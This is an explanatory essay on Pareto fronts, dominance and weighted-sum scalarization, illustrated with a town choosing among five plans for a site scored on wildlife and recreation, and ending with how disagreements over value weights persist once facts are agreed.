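# Global optimum versus Pareto front: why some value disagreements have no single best solution

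## What separates a single best option from a set of undominated ones?

A global optimum, or single best option, is an option at least as good as every other available option by the standard in use. When several standards apply at once, there may be no such option, only a set of undominated options called a Pareto front. An option is on the front if no other available option is better by at least one standard and at least as good by the rest. Engineers face a Pareto front when they trade a machine's cost against its noise, and economists face one when a policy helps some people and harms others. The front matters for disagreements about values because two people can agree on every fact about the options, reason correctly, and still choose different options on it.

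The idea comes from economics. In 1881 Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described the bargains between two traders from which no further exchange could benefit both. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist and engineer, extended the idea to whole economies and called such states optimal. The word is misleading, because an economy can have many such states and none is best by Pareto's definition. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) lists names used for the idea in other fields, including efficiency, noninferiority, admissibility (in statistics) and skyline (in database research). Its example of a skyline is a search for a hotel that is both cheap and close to the beach. The search engine drops every hotel for which a cheaper and closer one exists, and shows the traveller the rest.

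### Five plans for one site

Suppose a town owns a disused site and has five plans for it. Each plan has a score from 0 to 10 for each of two values, wildlife and recreation, and higher is better. A value is any respect in which options can be better or worse.

| Option | Plan | Wildlife | Recreation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed nature reserve | 10 | 2 |
| B | Reserve with footpaths | 8 | 6 |
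| C | Wooded park | 5 | 7 |
| D | Sports fields | 2 | 10 |
| E | Golf course | 5 | 5 |

B, the reserve with footpaths, scores higher than E, the golf course, on both wildlife (8 against 5) and recreation (6 against 5). A town that cares only about these two things has no reason to build E when it could have B. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one, so B dominates E. Formally, if s_i(x) is the score of option x on value i, then x dominates y when s_i(x) ≥ s_i(y) for every i and s_i(x) > s_i(y) for at least one i.

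C also dominates E, because they tie on wildlife at 5 and C scores higher on recreation, 7 to 5. Some authors use a stricter definition. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, requires the dominating design to be superior on every objective, so only B would dominate E. The two definitions differ only when options tie on an objective.

The other four plans, A, B, C and D, are undominated. No plan dominates A because no other plan scores at least 10 for wildlife, and no plan dominates D because no other plan matches its recreation score. A plan that dominated B would need at least 8 for wildlife and 6 for recreation, but only A reaches 8 for wildlife, and it scores just 2 for recreation. A plan that dominated C would need at least 5 for wildlife and 7 for recreation. A, B and E score high enough for wildlife but too low for recreation, while D scores high enough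 for recreation but only 2 for wildlife. The points for the four undominated plans form the Pareto front. On a graph with wildlife along the bottom and recreation up the side, they run from the lower right to the upper left, and each step along them gains some of one value and loses some of the other.

A plan that was best on both values would score (10, 10), the highest wildlife and recreation scores on the list. Engineers call this the ideal point or utopia point, and none of the town's plans reaches it.

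### Complete and incomplete rankings

Ranked on wildlife alone, A comes first, then B, then C and E tied, then D. This ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one top option. Dominance gives only an incomplete ranking. Of the ten pairs among the five plans, it ranks two, B over E and C over E, and leaves the other eight unranked.

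In *Reason and Justice*, a 2016 lecture, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes maximal options from optimal ones. An option is maximal if no available option is better than it, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other. Every optimal option is maximal, but when the ranking is incomplete, an option can be maximal without being optimal, as all four of the town's surviving plans are. Sen disputes that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it identifies an optimal option. On this view, the council can complete its reasoning soundly by rejecting E and choosing one of the other four plans, without showing that the chosen plan is the best.

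*Multiobjective Optimization* takes nearly the opposite view, that an engineer can optimize only one thing at a time and that anyone who picks one design from the front has indirectly chosen a single objective. This is partly right, since if the council picks B, anyone can then construct a scoring rule that ranks B first. But a rule derived from the choice could not have guided it, and a councillor who wanted D could just as easily construct a rule that favours D. *Multiobjective Optimization* also acknowledges that the objective behind a choice may be hard to formulate beforehand.

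### When one option is best on every value

A finite set of options always contains an undominated one. To find it, we can start at any option, such as E, move to one that dominates it, in this case B, and repeat until nothing dominates the option we have reached. This process must end because every move raises the total of the scores, so we can never return to an earlier option, and there are finitely many options. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in their Leiden University lecture notes *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, state the result for ordered sets in general and point out that infinite sets can lack such an element. For example, there is no largest whole number.

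A finite set of options contains one that is best on every value exactly when all the undominated options have identical scores, making the front a single point. If their scores are identical, every other option is dominated by one of them, so they are at least as good as everything else on every value. Conversely, an option that is best on every value dominates every option whose scores differ from its own, so only options with the same scores can be on the front. Emmerich and Deutz describe a single-point front as the case in which the objectives do not conflict.

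Conflict in this sense depends on the options as much as on the values. If B and E were the town's only plans, wildlife and recreation would not conflict, because B would be best on both. If an architect proposed a sixth plan scoring (10, 10), it would dominate all the others and be the single best option. *Multiobjective Optimization* describes how a single best option can arise when the objectives depend on separate design choices, so that an engineer can perfect each without affecting the other. If wildlife depended only on how the town managed a pond, and recreation only on how it laid out a playing field, the town could maximize both. Such cases are rare in engineering, where one part of a system usually affects the rest, and a site of fixed size is unlikely to be an exception.

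### Common misreadings of the front

The four plans on the front are incomparable rather than tied. Emmerich and Deutz call two options indifferent when each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable when neither is. In the town's case, neither A nor B dominates the other, and neither A nor E dominates the other. If that made each pair equally good, B would equal E, but B is better than E on both values. A tie would also mean that the choice doesn't matter, but people who go to the site to watch birds care whether the town chooses the closed reserve or the sports fields.

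The members of the front also differ from local optima. A local optimum, like the summit of a foothill, is better than everything near it but may be worse than something further away, so a wider search can improve on it. No plan on the town's list dominates A, B, C or D. Emmerich and Deutz also define a local version of being undominated, which E, the golf course, could satisfy. Suppose the council compared each plan only with plans that differ from it in one feature, and only A and D differed from E in this way. Neither dominates E, so E would be locally undominated, although B is better on both values.

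An undominated option isn't necessarily good, because dominance only compares it with the others on the list. Emmerich and Deutz give the example of four cars and a buyer who wants a low price and a high top speed.

| Car | Price (euros) | Top speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| VW Beetle | 3,000 | 120 |
| BMW | 50,000 | 210 |
| Lincoln limousine | 60,000 | 130 |
| Ferrari | 100,000 | 232 |

The BMW dominates the Lincoln, and nothing dominates the other three. But the BMW is silver. If the buyer refuses silver cars, that rules it out and the Lincoln joins the front, even though the Lincoln's price and speed haven't changed. An undominated option can also be worse for a particular person than a dominated one. Someone who cares only about recreation prefers the dominated golf course, which scores 5 on recreation, to the undominated closed reserve, which scores 2.

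An undominated option need not be fair. If three people divide a cake and each wants as much as possible, giving the whole cake to one of them is undominated, because every other division gives that person less.

### From values to people

The town's table compared options across values, while the cake example compares them across people. Dominance has the same form in both cases, so one option dominates another across people when it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Each coordinate is now a utility, which is a number for how good an option is for, or according to, one person. Edgeworth and Pareto had this sense in mind.

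The two fronts can differ. Suppose two residents, Ana and Ben, both want more wildlife and more recreation but weight them differently. Ana's utility is the recreation score plus three times the wildlife score. Ben's is the wildlife score plus twice the recreation score.

| Option | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 32 | 14 |
| B (8, 6) | 30 | 20 |
| C (5, 7) | 22 | 19 |
| D (2, 10) | 16 | 22 |
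| E (5, 5) | 20 | 15 |

Ana and Ben both prefer B to C, Ana by 30 to 22 and Ben by 20 to 19. B therefore dominates C for these two people, although no option dominates C on the values. Only A, B and D are undominated for both of them together.

The people's front lies inside the values' front in this example. The same is true whenever everyone counts more of each value as better, so that if one option dominates another on the values, everyone gives the first the higher utility. To see why, suppose an available option x dominates y on the values. Then everyone prefers x to y, so x also dominates y across the people. Any option that is undominated for the people must therefore be undominated on the values.

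The council can discard the golf course before it knows anything about its residents' priorities, as long as they agree on the scores and agree that higher scores are better. It cannot discard C that early, because whether C is dominated depends on who lives in the town. A third resident who counted recreation four times as heavily as wildlife would give C 33 and B 32, and C would be undominated again.

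The assumption can fail. A resident who wants quiet may count recreation as a bad thing and prefer E to B, and so may one who cares about the town's budget, which is not on the list of values at all. In either case the golf course can be undominated for the people while two plans dominate it on the values. (Some philosophers also deny that doing better on every value always makes an option better overall.)

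### How the front grows with the number of values

Adding a value tends to add options to the front and rarely removes any. If the car buyer also wants a long car, the 8-metre Lincoln joins the BMW on the front. An undominated option stays undominated when a value is added, unless another option ties with it on every old value and beats it on the new one. Emmerich and Deutz state this rule without the exception.

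Random scores give a way to measure the growth. Let n options have scores on d values, all of them independent and with no ties, and write A(n, d) for the average number of undominated options. With one value there is always a single winner, so A(n, 1) = 1. With more values,

A(n, d) = A(1, d−1)/1 + A(2, d−1)/2 + … + A(n, d−1)/n.

To see why, we can rank the options from best to worst on the last value. No option ranked below the kth can dominate it, since all of them are worse on that value. The k−1 options ranked above it already beat it there, so whether one of them dominates it depends only on the other d−1 values. The kth option is therefore undominated exactly when it is undominated among the first k options on those d−1 values. Because the scores are independent, ranking by the last value doesn't affect how the options compare on the others, so the first k are like any k random options.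 On average, A(k, d−1) of them are undominated on those d−1 values, and each is equally likely to be, so the kth option is undominated with probability A(k, d−1)/k. Adding these probabilities over all the ranks gives the formula.

Chen and colleagues derive the same sum another way. They let the options arrive one at a time, in random order, and count those that no earlier arrival dominates. Order of arrival works like one more value, on which earlier is better, so this count for d values has the same distribution as the size of the front for d+1 values.

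For two values, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 options. Repeating the step gives the results for three or more values.

| Number of values | Average number undominated, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

A common approximation for the size of the front, with n options and d values, is (ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!. It is accurate when d is fixed and n is very large. For 1,000 options and ten values it gives about 99, which is too low by a factor of nearly eight, so it is a poor guide for lists of realistic length.

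Real scores are seldom independent. The front is shorter when two values rise and fall together, with only one option if they agree completely, and longer when one value tends to fall as the other rises. Chen and colleagues contrast fronts that grow like ln n for two independent values, where n is the number of options, with fronts that grow like the square root of n for two values that are roughly negatively correlated. In one negatively correlated model, where the two scores can never add up to more than a fixed total, their formula gives about 55 undominated options in 1,000, compared with 7.5 for independent values. Wildlife and recreation on a site of limited area are probably negatively correlated too.

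*Fast Linear Expected-Time Algorithms for Computing Maxima and Convex Hulls* (Bentley, Clarkson and Levine, 1993) describes an almanac that rated 329 US metropolitan areas on nine values, including climate, housing, cost and health care, and ranked them by adding the nine scores with equal weight. Other analysts then varied the weights and found that 134 of the areas could come first and 150 could come last. An area that comes first outright under some set of weights is undominated, so many of the areas must have been on the Pareto front. If the nine values were independent, about 260 of the 329 areas would be undominated on average.

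With enough values, dominance stops ruling out options. Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that, for n options with independent scores, this change happens at about 2.885 × ln n values. As n grows, the number of dominated options grows without limit if the number of values is well below that threshold, and the chance of even one dominated option goes to zero if it is well above. For 1,000 options the threshold is about 20 values, which a rough count explains. One option beats another on all 20 values with probability 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, and 1,000 options make 999,000 ordered pairs. A council comparing 1,000 plans on 20 unrelated criteria should therefore expect about 0.95 cases of dominance, enough to rule out about one plan.

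## Can weights turn the undominated options into a single best one?

Ruling out the dominated plans leaves the town with four, and with a longer list of values nearly all the plans might remain. The usual way to choose one is to give each value a weight, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. This weighted sum gives every option a single number, so all the options can be ranked and one comes out on top. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies* (Gaievskyi, Delfrate and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies, two thirds of them about COVID-19. All but two weighted their criteria, and the weighted sum was the most common way of combining the results.

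Let w be the weight on wildlife and 1 − w the weight on recreation, with w between 0 and 1.

| Option | Weighted sum | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 2 + 8w | 4.4 | 6 | 8.4 |
| B (8, 6) | 6 + 2w | 6.6 | 7 | 7.6 |
| C (5, 7) | 7 − 2w | 6.4 | 6 | 5.4 |
| D (2, 10) | 10 − 8w | 7.6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| E (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

D, the sports fields, comes first when w is below 0.4. B, the reserve with footpaths, comes first when w is between 0.4 and 2/3, and A, the closed reserve, comes first when w is above 2/3. C, the wooded park, never comes first. It beats B only when w is below 1/4 and beats D only when w is above 1/2, so at least one of B and D is always ahead of it.

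Apart from ties at 0.4 and 2/3, every choice of w gives the town a single best plan. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows more generally that the winning scores are unique for almost all positive weights. Analysts often also check how far a weight can move before the ranking changes. *Weight stability intervals for multi criteria decision analysis* (2026) defines this range as the weight stability interval. If the council starts at w = 0.45, B stays first from 0.4 to 2/3, but the full order (B, D, C, A, E) holds only from 0.4 to 0.5.

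### Weights as exchange rates

Only the ratio of the weights affects the order of the plans. If the council doubled both weights, every total would double and the order would stay the same. The ratio w/(1 − w) is the number of recreation points that make up for losing one wildlife point, which is 2/3 at w = 0.4 and 2 at w = 2/3.

The thresholds come from the trade-offs between plans. Moving from D to B gains 6 wildlife points and loses 4 recreation points, so it is worth doing if a wildlife point is worth more than 2/3 of a recreation point. Moving from B to A gains 2 wildlife points and loses 4 recreation points, so it is worth doing only if a wildlife point is worth more than 2 recreation points. Ana therefore prefers A, because she counts a wildlife point as worth 3 recreation points, and Ben prefers D, because he counts it as worth half of one.

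The same reasoning explains why no weights make C the best option. Moving from D to C gains 3 points of wildlife and loses 3 of recreation, so anyone who chooses C over D must value a wildlife point at 1 recreation point or more. Moving from C to B gains 3 points of wildlife and loses only 1 of recreation, so anyone who chooses C over B must value a wildlife point at 1/3 of a recreation point or less. No rate meets both conditions.

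A weighted sum values every extra point on a scale equally, which may misrepresent what people care about. Residents might care a great deal about raising wildlife from 2 to 5 and very little about raising it from 5 to 8. Decision analysts deal with this by converting the scores before weighting them. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes one method, in which the analyst asks a person for the midpoint of a scale. The person would give up as much of something else to get from the bottom of the scale to the midpoint as to get from the midpoint to the top. Suppose the conversion leaves wildlife scores of 2 and 10 unchanged but turns 5 into 8 and 8 into 9. With a weight of 0.4 on converted wildlife, C wins with 7.4, followed by B with 7.2, D with 6.8 and A with 5.2. Whether any weights can select C therefore depends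 on how the council measures wildlife.

Adding the converted scores also assumes that the worth of a gain on one value doesn't depend on the level of the others. If residents care more about birds when there are footpaths to watch them from, no weights on the two separate scores will capture that.

### Why equal weights are not neutral

With equal weights, B wins with 7 points, while A, C and D score 6 each. Suppose a consultant marks recreation out of 20 instead of 10, which doubles every recreation score. The plans haven't changed, but D now scores 11 and B scores 10, so D wins. To keep the old result, the council would have to give recreation half the weight of wildlife.

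A common remedy is to rescale each value so that the worst option on the list scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes the units but makes the result depend on which options are on the list. If the council has already ruled out A, B scores 1 for wildlife and 0.2 for recreation after rescaling, while D scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, B leads by 1.2 to 1. Then someone proposes a car park that scores 0 for wildlife and 5 for recreation before rescaling. Every other plan dominates it, but it lowers the bottom of the wildlife scale. D's rescaled wildlife score rises from 0 to 0.25, the other rescaled scores for B and D stay the same, and D wins by 1.25 to 1.2. The council can undo this only by raising the weight on wildlife by a third, to match the wider range.

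A value's weight therefore has to grow with the range of its scores. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested two ways of asking people for weights in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), and with both, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Fischer found in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) that when people directly rated how important each value was, their ratings did not change with the range at all. This is understandable, since someone who calls wildlife "twice as important" as recreation hasn't said how much of either they mean.

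Direct rating is still common. Mercati, Vassallo and Donnaloja (2026), in *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context*, reviewed 19 studies. Nine used direct rating, and six used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare the importance of criteria two at a time. According to the review's comparison of methods, neither technique produces weights that work as exchange rates. Swing weighting does, because people compare improvements from the worst level of each criterion to the best, but only one study used it.

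Asking about trade-offs is better in principle, but the answers still depend on how the analyst asks. Sun and colleagues had 336 people consider flats that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. One participant valued cutting the commute from 15 to 5 kilometres as much as cutting the rent from 1,500 to 1,000 euros, and valued having the shops 100 metres away instead of 500 as much as cutting the rent from 1,500 to 1,200 euros. These answers imply that the commute should weigh 1.67 times as much as the shops. But when the participant traded the commute against the shops directly, the answer implied a ratio of 2.

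Across the whole sample, the value people ranked second of three received an average weight of 0.272 when they traded the other values against their most important one, and 0.331 when they traded the other values against their least important one. The researchers then used both sets of weights to rank simulated lists of five undominated flats. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, which corresponds to one or two of the ten pairs of flats being in opposite order.

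Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level of whichever value they are adjusting and don't move far enough from it. They recommend asking both kinds of question and choosing the weights that fit all the answers best. The resulting weights lie between the two extremes or equal one of them, but the experiment had no independent measure of what people care about, so it doesn't show that these weights are closer to it. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a different approach, in planning software at a food-delivery company. Because scales, units and non-linear trade-offs make weights hard to interpret, the software lets users look at proposed solutions and ask for changes in ordinary language.

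### Which options a weighted sum can select

Suppose the council has settled its units and weights. If all the weights are positive, the option with the highest weighted sum, x, is always undominated. To prove this, suppose some available option y dominates x. Then y scores at least as high as x on every value and higher on at least one. Because the weights are positive, y also has a higher weighted sum than x, which contradicts the assumption that x has the highest.

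The proof fails if a weight is zero. If the council put all the weight on wildlife, a neglected reserve scoring (10, 1) would tie with A for first place, although A dominates it. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) state in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* that even then, no option beats a winner on every value at once.

The converse, that every undominated option has the highest weighted sum for some weights, does not always hold. It holds if the set of attainable scores is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent.

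Consider a graph with wildlife scores along the bottom and recreation scores up the side. Suppose the attainable scores fill a quarter of a disc, with its corner at zero and its curved edge facing up and to the right. The curved edge is the Pareto front. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right with a steepness of w/(1 − w). A higher sum moves the line outwards without tilting it, so the last attainable point the line touches as it slides outwards has the highest weighted sum. Changing the weights tilts the line and moves that last point along the curved edge.

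The proof starts with any undominated point p and the region above and to the right of it, where every point is better than p on both values. No attainable point lies in that region, because it would dominate p. The region and the attainable set are both convex and have no point in common, so a standard theorem of geometry shows that a straight line separates them. The line must pass through p, since p is attainable and the region comes as close to p as we like. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region, so it slopes downwards or is horizontal or vertical, and its slope gives weights that are positive or zero. No attainable point lies beyond the line, so none has a higher weighted sum than p. With more than two values, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

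Some points at the ends of the front can be selected only by giving one value zero weight. At the top of a quarter-disc of radius 10, gaining the first whole point of wildlife means giving up only 0.05 points of recreation, and gaining the first tenth of a point means giving up only 0.0005. The smaller the step, the better the rate, so with any positive weight on wildlife, some step away from the top raises the weighted total. Emmerich and Deutz give the general rule that positive weights are enough wherever the rate of exchange has an upper limit.

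The options would form a convex set if a council could divide a budget between wildlife and recreation in any proportion, with each extra euro buying less than the one before. But the town has five separate plans. The straight line from D (2, 10) to B (8, 6) passes through (5, 8), one point above C at (5, 7), so C lies in a dent in the front. A line sliding outwards therefore always passes C before it reaches at least one of B and D.

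An undominated option that no weights select is called unsupported. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) assigns to each option the set of weights that make it a winner. That set runs from 0 to 0.4 for D, from 0.4 to 2/3 for B and from 2/3 to 1 for A. For C it is empty. If an architect raised C's recreation score to 8, C would tie with B and D at w = 0.4 but would still never win outright.

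Trying more weights doesn't help. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2020) describes an algorithm from 1979 that starts from the two extreme options, here A and D, and uses the slope of the line between them to set the next weights. That gives w = 0.5, which finds B. The line from D to B then gives w = 0.4, and the line from B to A gives w = 2/3. Neither finds a new option, so the search stops without finding C.

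*Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that in problems built from many separate choices, the number of unsupported options may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. De Weer and colleagues show how such dents arise in engineering. They compared three layouts of bars for holding up a load, trading the amount of material against stiffness. Within any one layout the problem is convex, but the best layout depends on the amount of material, and the combined front has a jump wherever the best layout changes. Plans of different kinds for one site are likely to produce dents for the same reason. De Weer and colleagues also list many recent papers in their field that still rely on weighted sums.

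Weights can miss every compromise. Emmerich and Deutz point out that when the whole front bends inwards, weighted sums find only its two ends. If the town's only plans scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), then whatever the weights, the middle plan would total 4 and the better of the other two would total at least 5. A resident who preferred the middle plan could not express that preference as weights on these scores.

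### Choosing the smallest shortfall

A different rule can select C. It measures how far each plan falls short of the ideal point (10, 10), multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and judges the plan by the larger of the two results. The plan with the smallest such figure wins. Mathematicians call this figure the weighted Chebyshev distance. With weights of 3/8 on wildlife and 5/8 on recreation, C wins:

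| Option | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 8 | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 0.75 and 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 5 and 3 | 1.875 and 1.875 | 1.875 |
| D | 8 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| E | 5 and 5 | 1.875 and 3.125 | 3.125 |

C falls short by 5 on wildlife and 3 on recreation, so weighting those values in the ratio 3 to 5 makes its two weighted shortfalls equal. A plan with a lower figure would have to fall short by less than C on both values. It would then dominate C, and no plan does. The same method works for any undominated option that falls short on every value. A and D each match the ideal on one value, and they win when that value has enough weight. As the weight on wildlife rises from 0 to 1, D wins up to 3/11, C from 3/11 to 4/9, B from 4/9 to 0.8, and A above 0.8.

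Unlike a weighted sum with positive weights, the rule can leave a dominated option tied for first place. If C, D and E were the only plans and the target were still (10, 10), equal weights would give both C and E a figure of 2.5, although C dominates E. Emmerich and Deutz describe the usual fix, which is to add a tiny multiple of the total to break such ties.

Unlike exchange rates, these weights don't let a gain in one value make up for a shortfall in the other. If C's recreation score rose from 7 to 9, its figure would stay at 1.875, because its wildlife shortfall would still set the figure. The rule suits someone who thinks the worst-served value should decide, but someone who would trade one value for the other at a steady rate has no reason to use it. The rule also gives no reason to prefer C to B, since the weights of 3/8 and 5/8 came from C's own scores. Ceyhan describes a 1983 procedure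 by Steuer and Choo that leaves that choice to the person deciding. It uses many different weights to generate a sample of undominated options, has the person pick one, and then narrows the range of weights around that pick.

### Replacing C with a lottery

A defender of weighted sums can reply that C isn't worth selecting. If the council tossed a coin between B and D, the average scores would be 5 for wildlife and 8 for recreation. That matches C on wildlife and beats it on recreation, so the lottery dominates C in expectation. Allowing lotteries adds the points on the straight lines between plans and makes the set of attainable averages convex. Every undominated lottery then maximizes some weighted sum.

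The reply is fair if people care about averages or totals. Suppose the town has two identical sites and wants as much wildlife and recreation as possible across both. Building C on both sites gives a total of (10, 14), while building B on one and D on the other gives (10, 16), without a coin toss. A long series of similar choices works the same way. Averaging can even be fair for a single choice, if the council has set its scores so that it values a coin toss between 2 and 8 exactly as much as a certain 5.

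But with ordinary scores and only one site, the town can't build an average. The coin flip gives it either B or D, and D has a wildlife score of 2. Suppose a rare bird needs a wildlife score of at least 5 to survive on the site. C is certain to protect the bird and offers more recreation than B, while the coin flip has a 50% chance of losing the bird. A council that prefers C for this reason isn't miscalculating.

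### The fungibility argument

An online essay, *A fungibility theorem*, extends the averaging reply from single choices to whole lives. Building on an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong, it considers policies, each of which fixes what a person will do (or with what probabilities) after any sequence of observations. The person has several values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilization, and judges a policy by how much of each it can be expected to produce. The person could toss a coin today between any two policies, so the set of attainable expectations is convex, and every undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum. It follows that anyone who never accepts a dominated policy acts as if maximizing one weighted sum of their values. The values are then fungible, meaning that each has a price in terms of the others. (The economist John Harsanyi proved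 a similar theorem about combining different people's utilities.)

Suppose the council builds A on one of the town's two identical sites and D on the other. By choosing A over B, it gives up 4 points of recreation for 2 of wildlife. By choosing D over B, it refuses to give up 4 points of recreation for 6 of wildlife. Its total is (12, 12), but B on both sites would have given (16, 12). By using two different exchange rates, the council has lost 4 points of wildlife without gaining any recreation. Someone might still prefer one undisturbed reserve and one full set of sports fields to two compromises, but then the total scores leave out something that person values.

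Readers of the essay objected that a person can always choose an undominated option without maximizing any one weighted sum, because different sets of options may require different weights. Suppose a council always picks the plan whose lower score is highest. On the original site, it picks B, whose lower score is 6. On a second site, it picks G, scoring (4, 4), over F, scoring (9, 3). Both picks are undominated, but B wins a weighted sum only if w is between 0.4 and 2/3, and G beats F only if w is at most 1/6.

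The reply is to judge the two choices together, as a single policy. B and G total (12, 10), while C and F total (14, 10), so the council's pair of choices is dominated even though neither choice is dominated on its own site. If the council applied its rule to the totals instead, it would pick D and F, which total (11, 13). A single set of weights would then fit, because any w between 1/6 and 0.4 makes both choices best.

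This reply works only if the council knows in advance that the second site is coming. If it expects one site, its rule selects B and implies a weight of at least 0.4. If it expects both, the same rule selects D on the first site and implies a weight of at most 0.4. The council has the same values in both cases, and only its expectations differ. Wei Dai and other commenters made this point about beliefs in general. An addendum to the essay accepts it, and leaves open whether a person should derive the weights from their present or past beliefs.

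Even when one set of weights fits the chosen option, people may have chosen it without using those weights. A commenter on the essay imagined two people who use a bargaining rule to find an option, read the weights off the slope of the front at that point, and then program a machine to maximize the weighted sum. The machine would only return the option they had already found.

The council is in the same position if it picks B and then reports a weight of 0.5. That weight fits the choice, but so does any other weight between 0.4 and 2/3. To justify B, the council needs a reason to value a wildlife point at between 2/3 and 2 recreation points. The supporting-line theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist when the attainable set is convex, but it gives no reason to adopt them.

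## Which value disagreements remain once the facts are agreed?

The council needs a reason for its weights, and the residents may offer conflicting reasons. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third resident, Cleo, all accept every score in the town's table, but Ana now puts a weight of 0.8 on wildlife, Ben 0.55 and Cleo 0.2, with the rest on recreation. A wildlife point is then worth 4 recreation points to Ana, about 1.2 to Ben and 0.25 to Cleo.

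| Option | Ana (0.8) | Ben (0.55) | Cleo (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed reserve (10, 2) | 8.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| B: reserve with footpaths (8, 6) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| C: wooded park (5, 7) | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| D: sports fields (2, 10) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| E: golf course (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ana chooses A, Ben chooses B and Cleo chooses D.

### Four things people can disagree about

People arguing over the site may disagree about what the plans will cause, which plans are possible, which values count, or how much each counts.

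Evidence can settle disputes about what the plans will cause. If Cleo doubted that the closed reserve would attract many birds, a survey of similar reserves might change her mind. Many moral disputes are also partly about effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes people who differ over the death penalty because they expect it to have different effects. Stipulating the effects is one way to find out whether anything else divides them. *An Alternative to Relativism* supposes that the death penalty does deter crime, and considers it possible that thoughtful people would still disagree about whether it is immoral, however much they learned.

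A new plan can end a dispute without changing anyone's values, even if it falls short of the ideal point of (10, 10) and doesn't dominate the plans people already favour. A plan scoring 8.5 on both values would total 8.5 whatever the weights. Ana and Cleo each give their present favourites 8.4 and Ben gives his 7.1, so all three would switch, although the new plan has less wildlife than A and less recreation than D.

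Evidence can help with a dispute about which values count, depending on why people hold them. A resident who values trees only because they shelter birds may stop valuing them after learning that the birds nest in reeds, but a resident who values trees for their own sake has no reason to stop.

The remaining disagreements are about weights, and removing dominated options can't settle them, because the same options are removed whatever positive weights people use. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes one such case, the allocation of donated livers. Offering a liver over a wider area gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and put the organ at risk. Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US data to simulate hundreds of allocation rules. For each rule, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, the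 distance the organs travelled and how ill the recipients were. This let them discard the dominated rules, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers, because no simulation could establish how many deaths a given gain in regional equality is worth.

### Agreement over a range of weights

People with different weights can still agree on a lot. Anyone whose weight on wildlife is above 1/4 prefers B to C. If Cleo's weight were 0.3 instead of 0.2, all three residents would prefer B to C, and the council could drop C even though no plan dominates it on the values. If everyone's weight were between 0.45 and 0.6, they would all choose B. They could still disagree about the runner-up, which is D at 0.45 and A at 0.6, but that would matter only if B became unavailable.

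| Everyone's weight on wildlife is between | Comparisons everyone accepts | Pairs ranked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | B and C beat E | 2 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | Also, B beats C | 3 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | Also, B beats A, and D beats E | 5 |
| 0.45 and 0.6 | B beats every other plan, and every other plan beats E | 7 |

Each plan's total changes at a steady rate as the weight changes, so a plan that is ahead of another at both ends of the range is also ahead everywhere in between. The council therefore only needs to ask the residents with the highest and lowest weights. Ana, whose weight is 0.8, and Cleo, whose weight is 0.2, agree on only two comparisons, the same two in which one plan dominates the other.

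We can rank one option above another when it has the higher weighted sum under every set of weights that anyone considers acceptable. This ranking is usually incomplete. If every set of positive weights is acceptable, the ranking is the same as dominance. As the acceptable range narrows, we can rank more pairs, until only one set of weights remains and we can rank them all.

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, developed this idea for comparisons between people. Economists had assumed that different people's welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and Sen set out a continuum of assumptions between the two. In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gives the example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of the other Romans. With invented numbers, suppose Nero gained 100 units on his own scale and 10,000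 Romans each lost 10 on theirs. To approve of the fire, someone would have to count one of Nero's units as worth more than 1,000 of anyone else's. Two people who count it as worth 1 and 50 disagree widely, but both condemn the fire. Sen argues that such limited comparisons are often enough for a decision.

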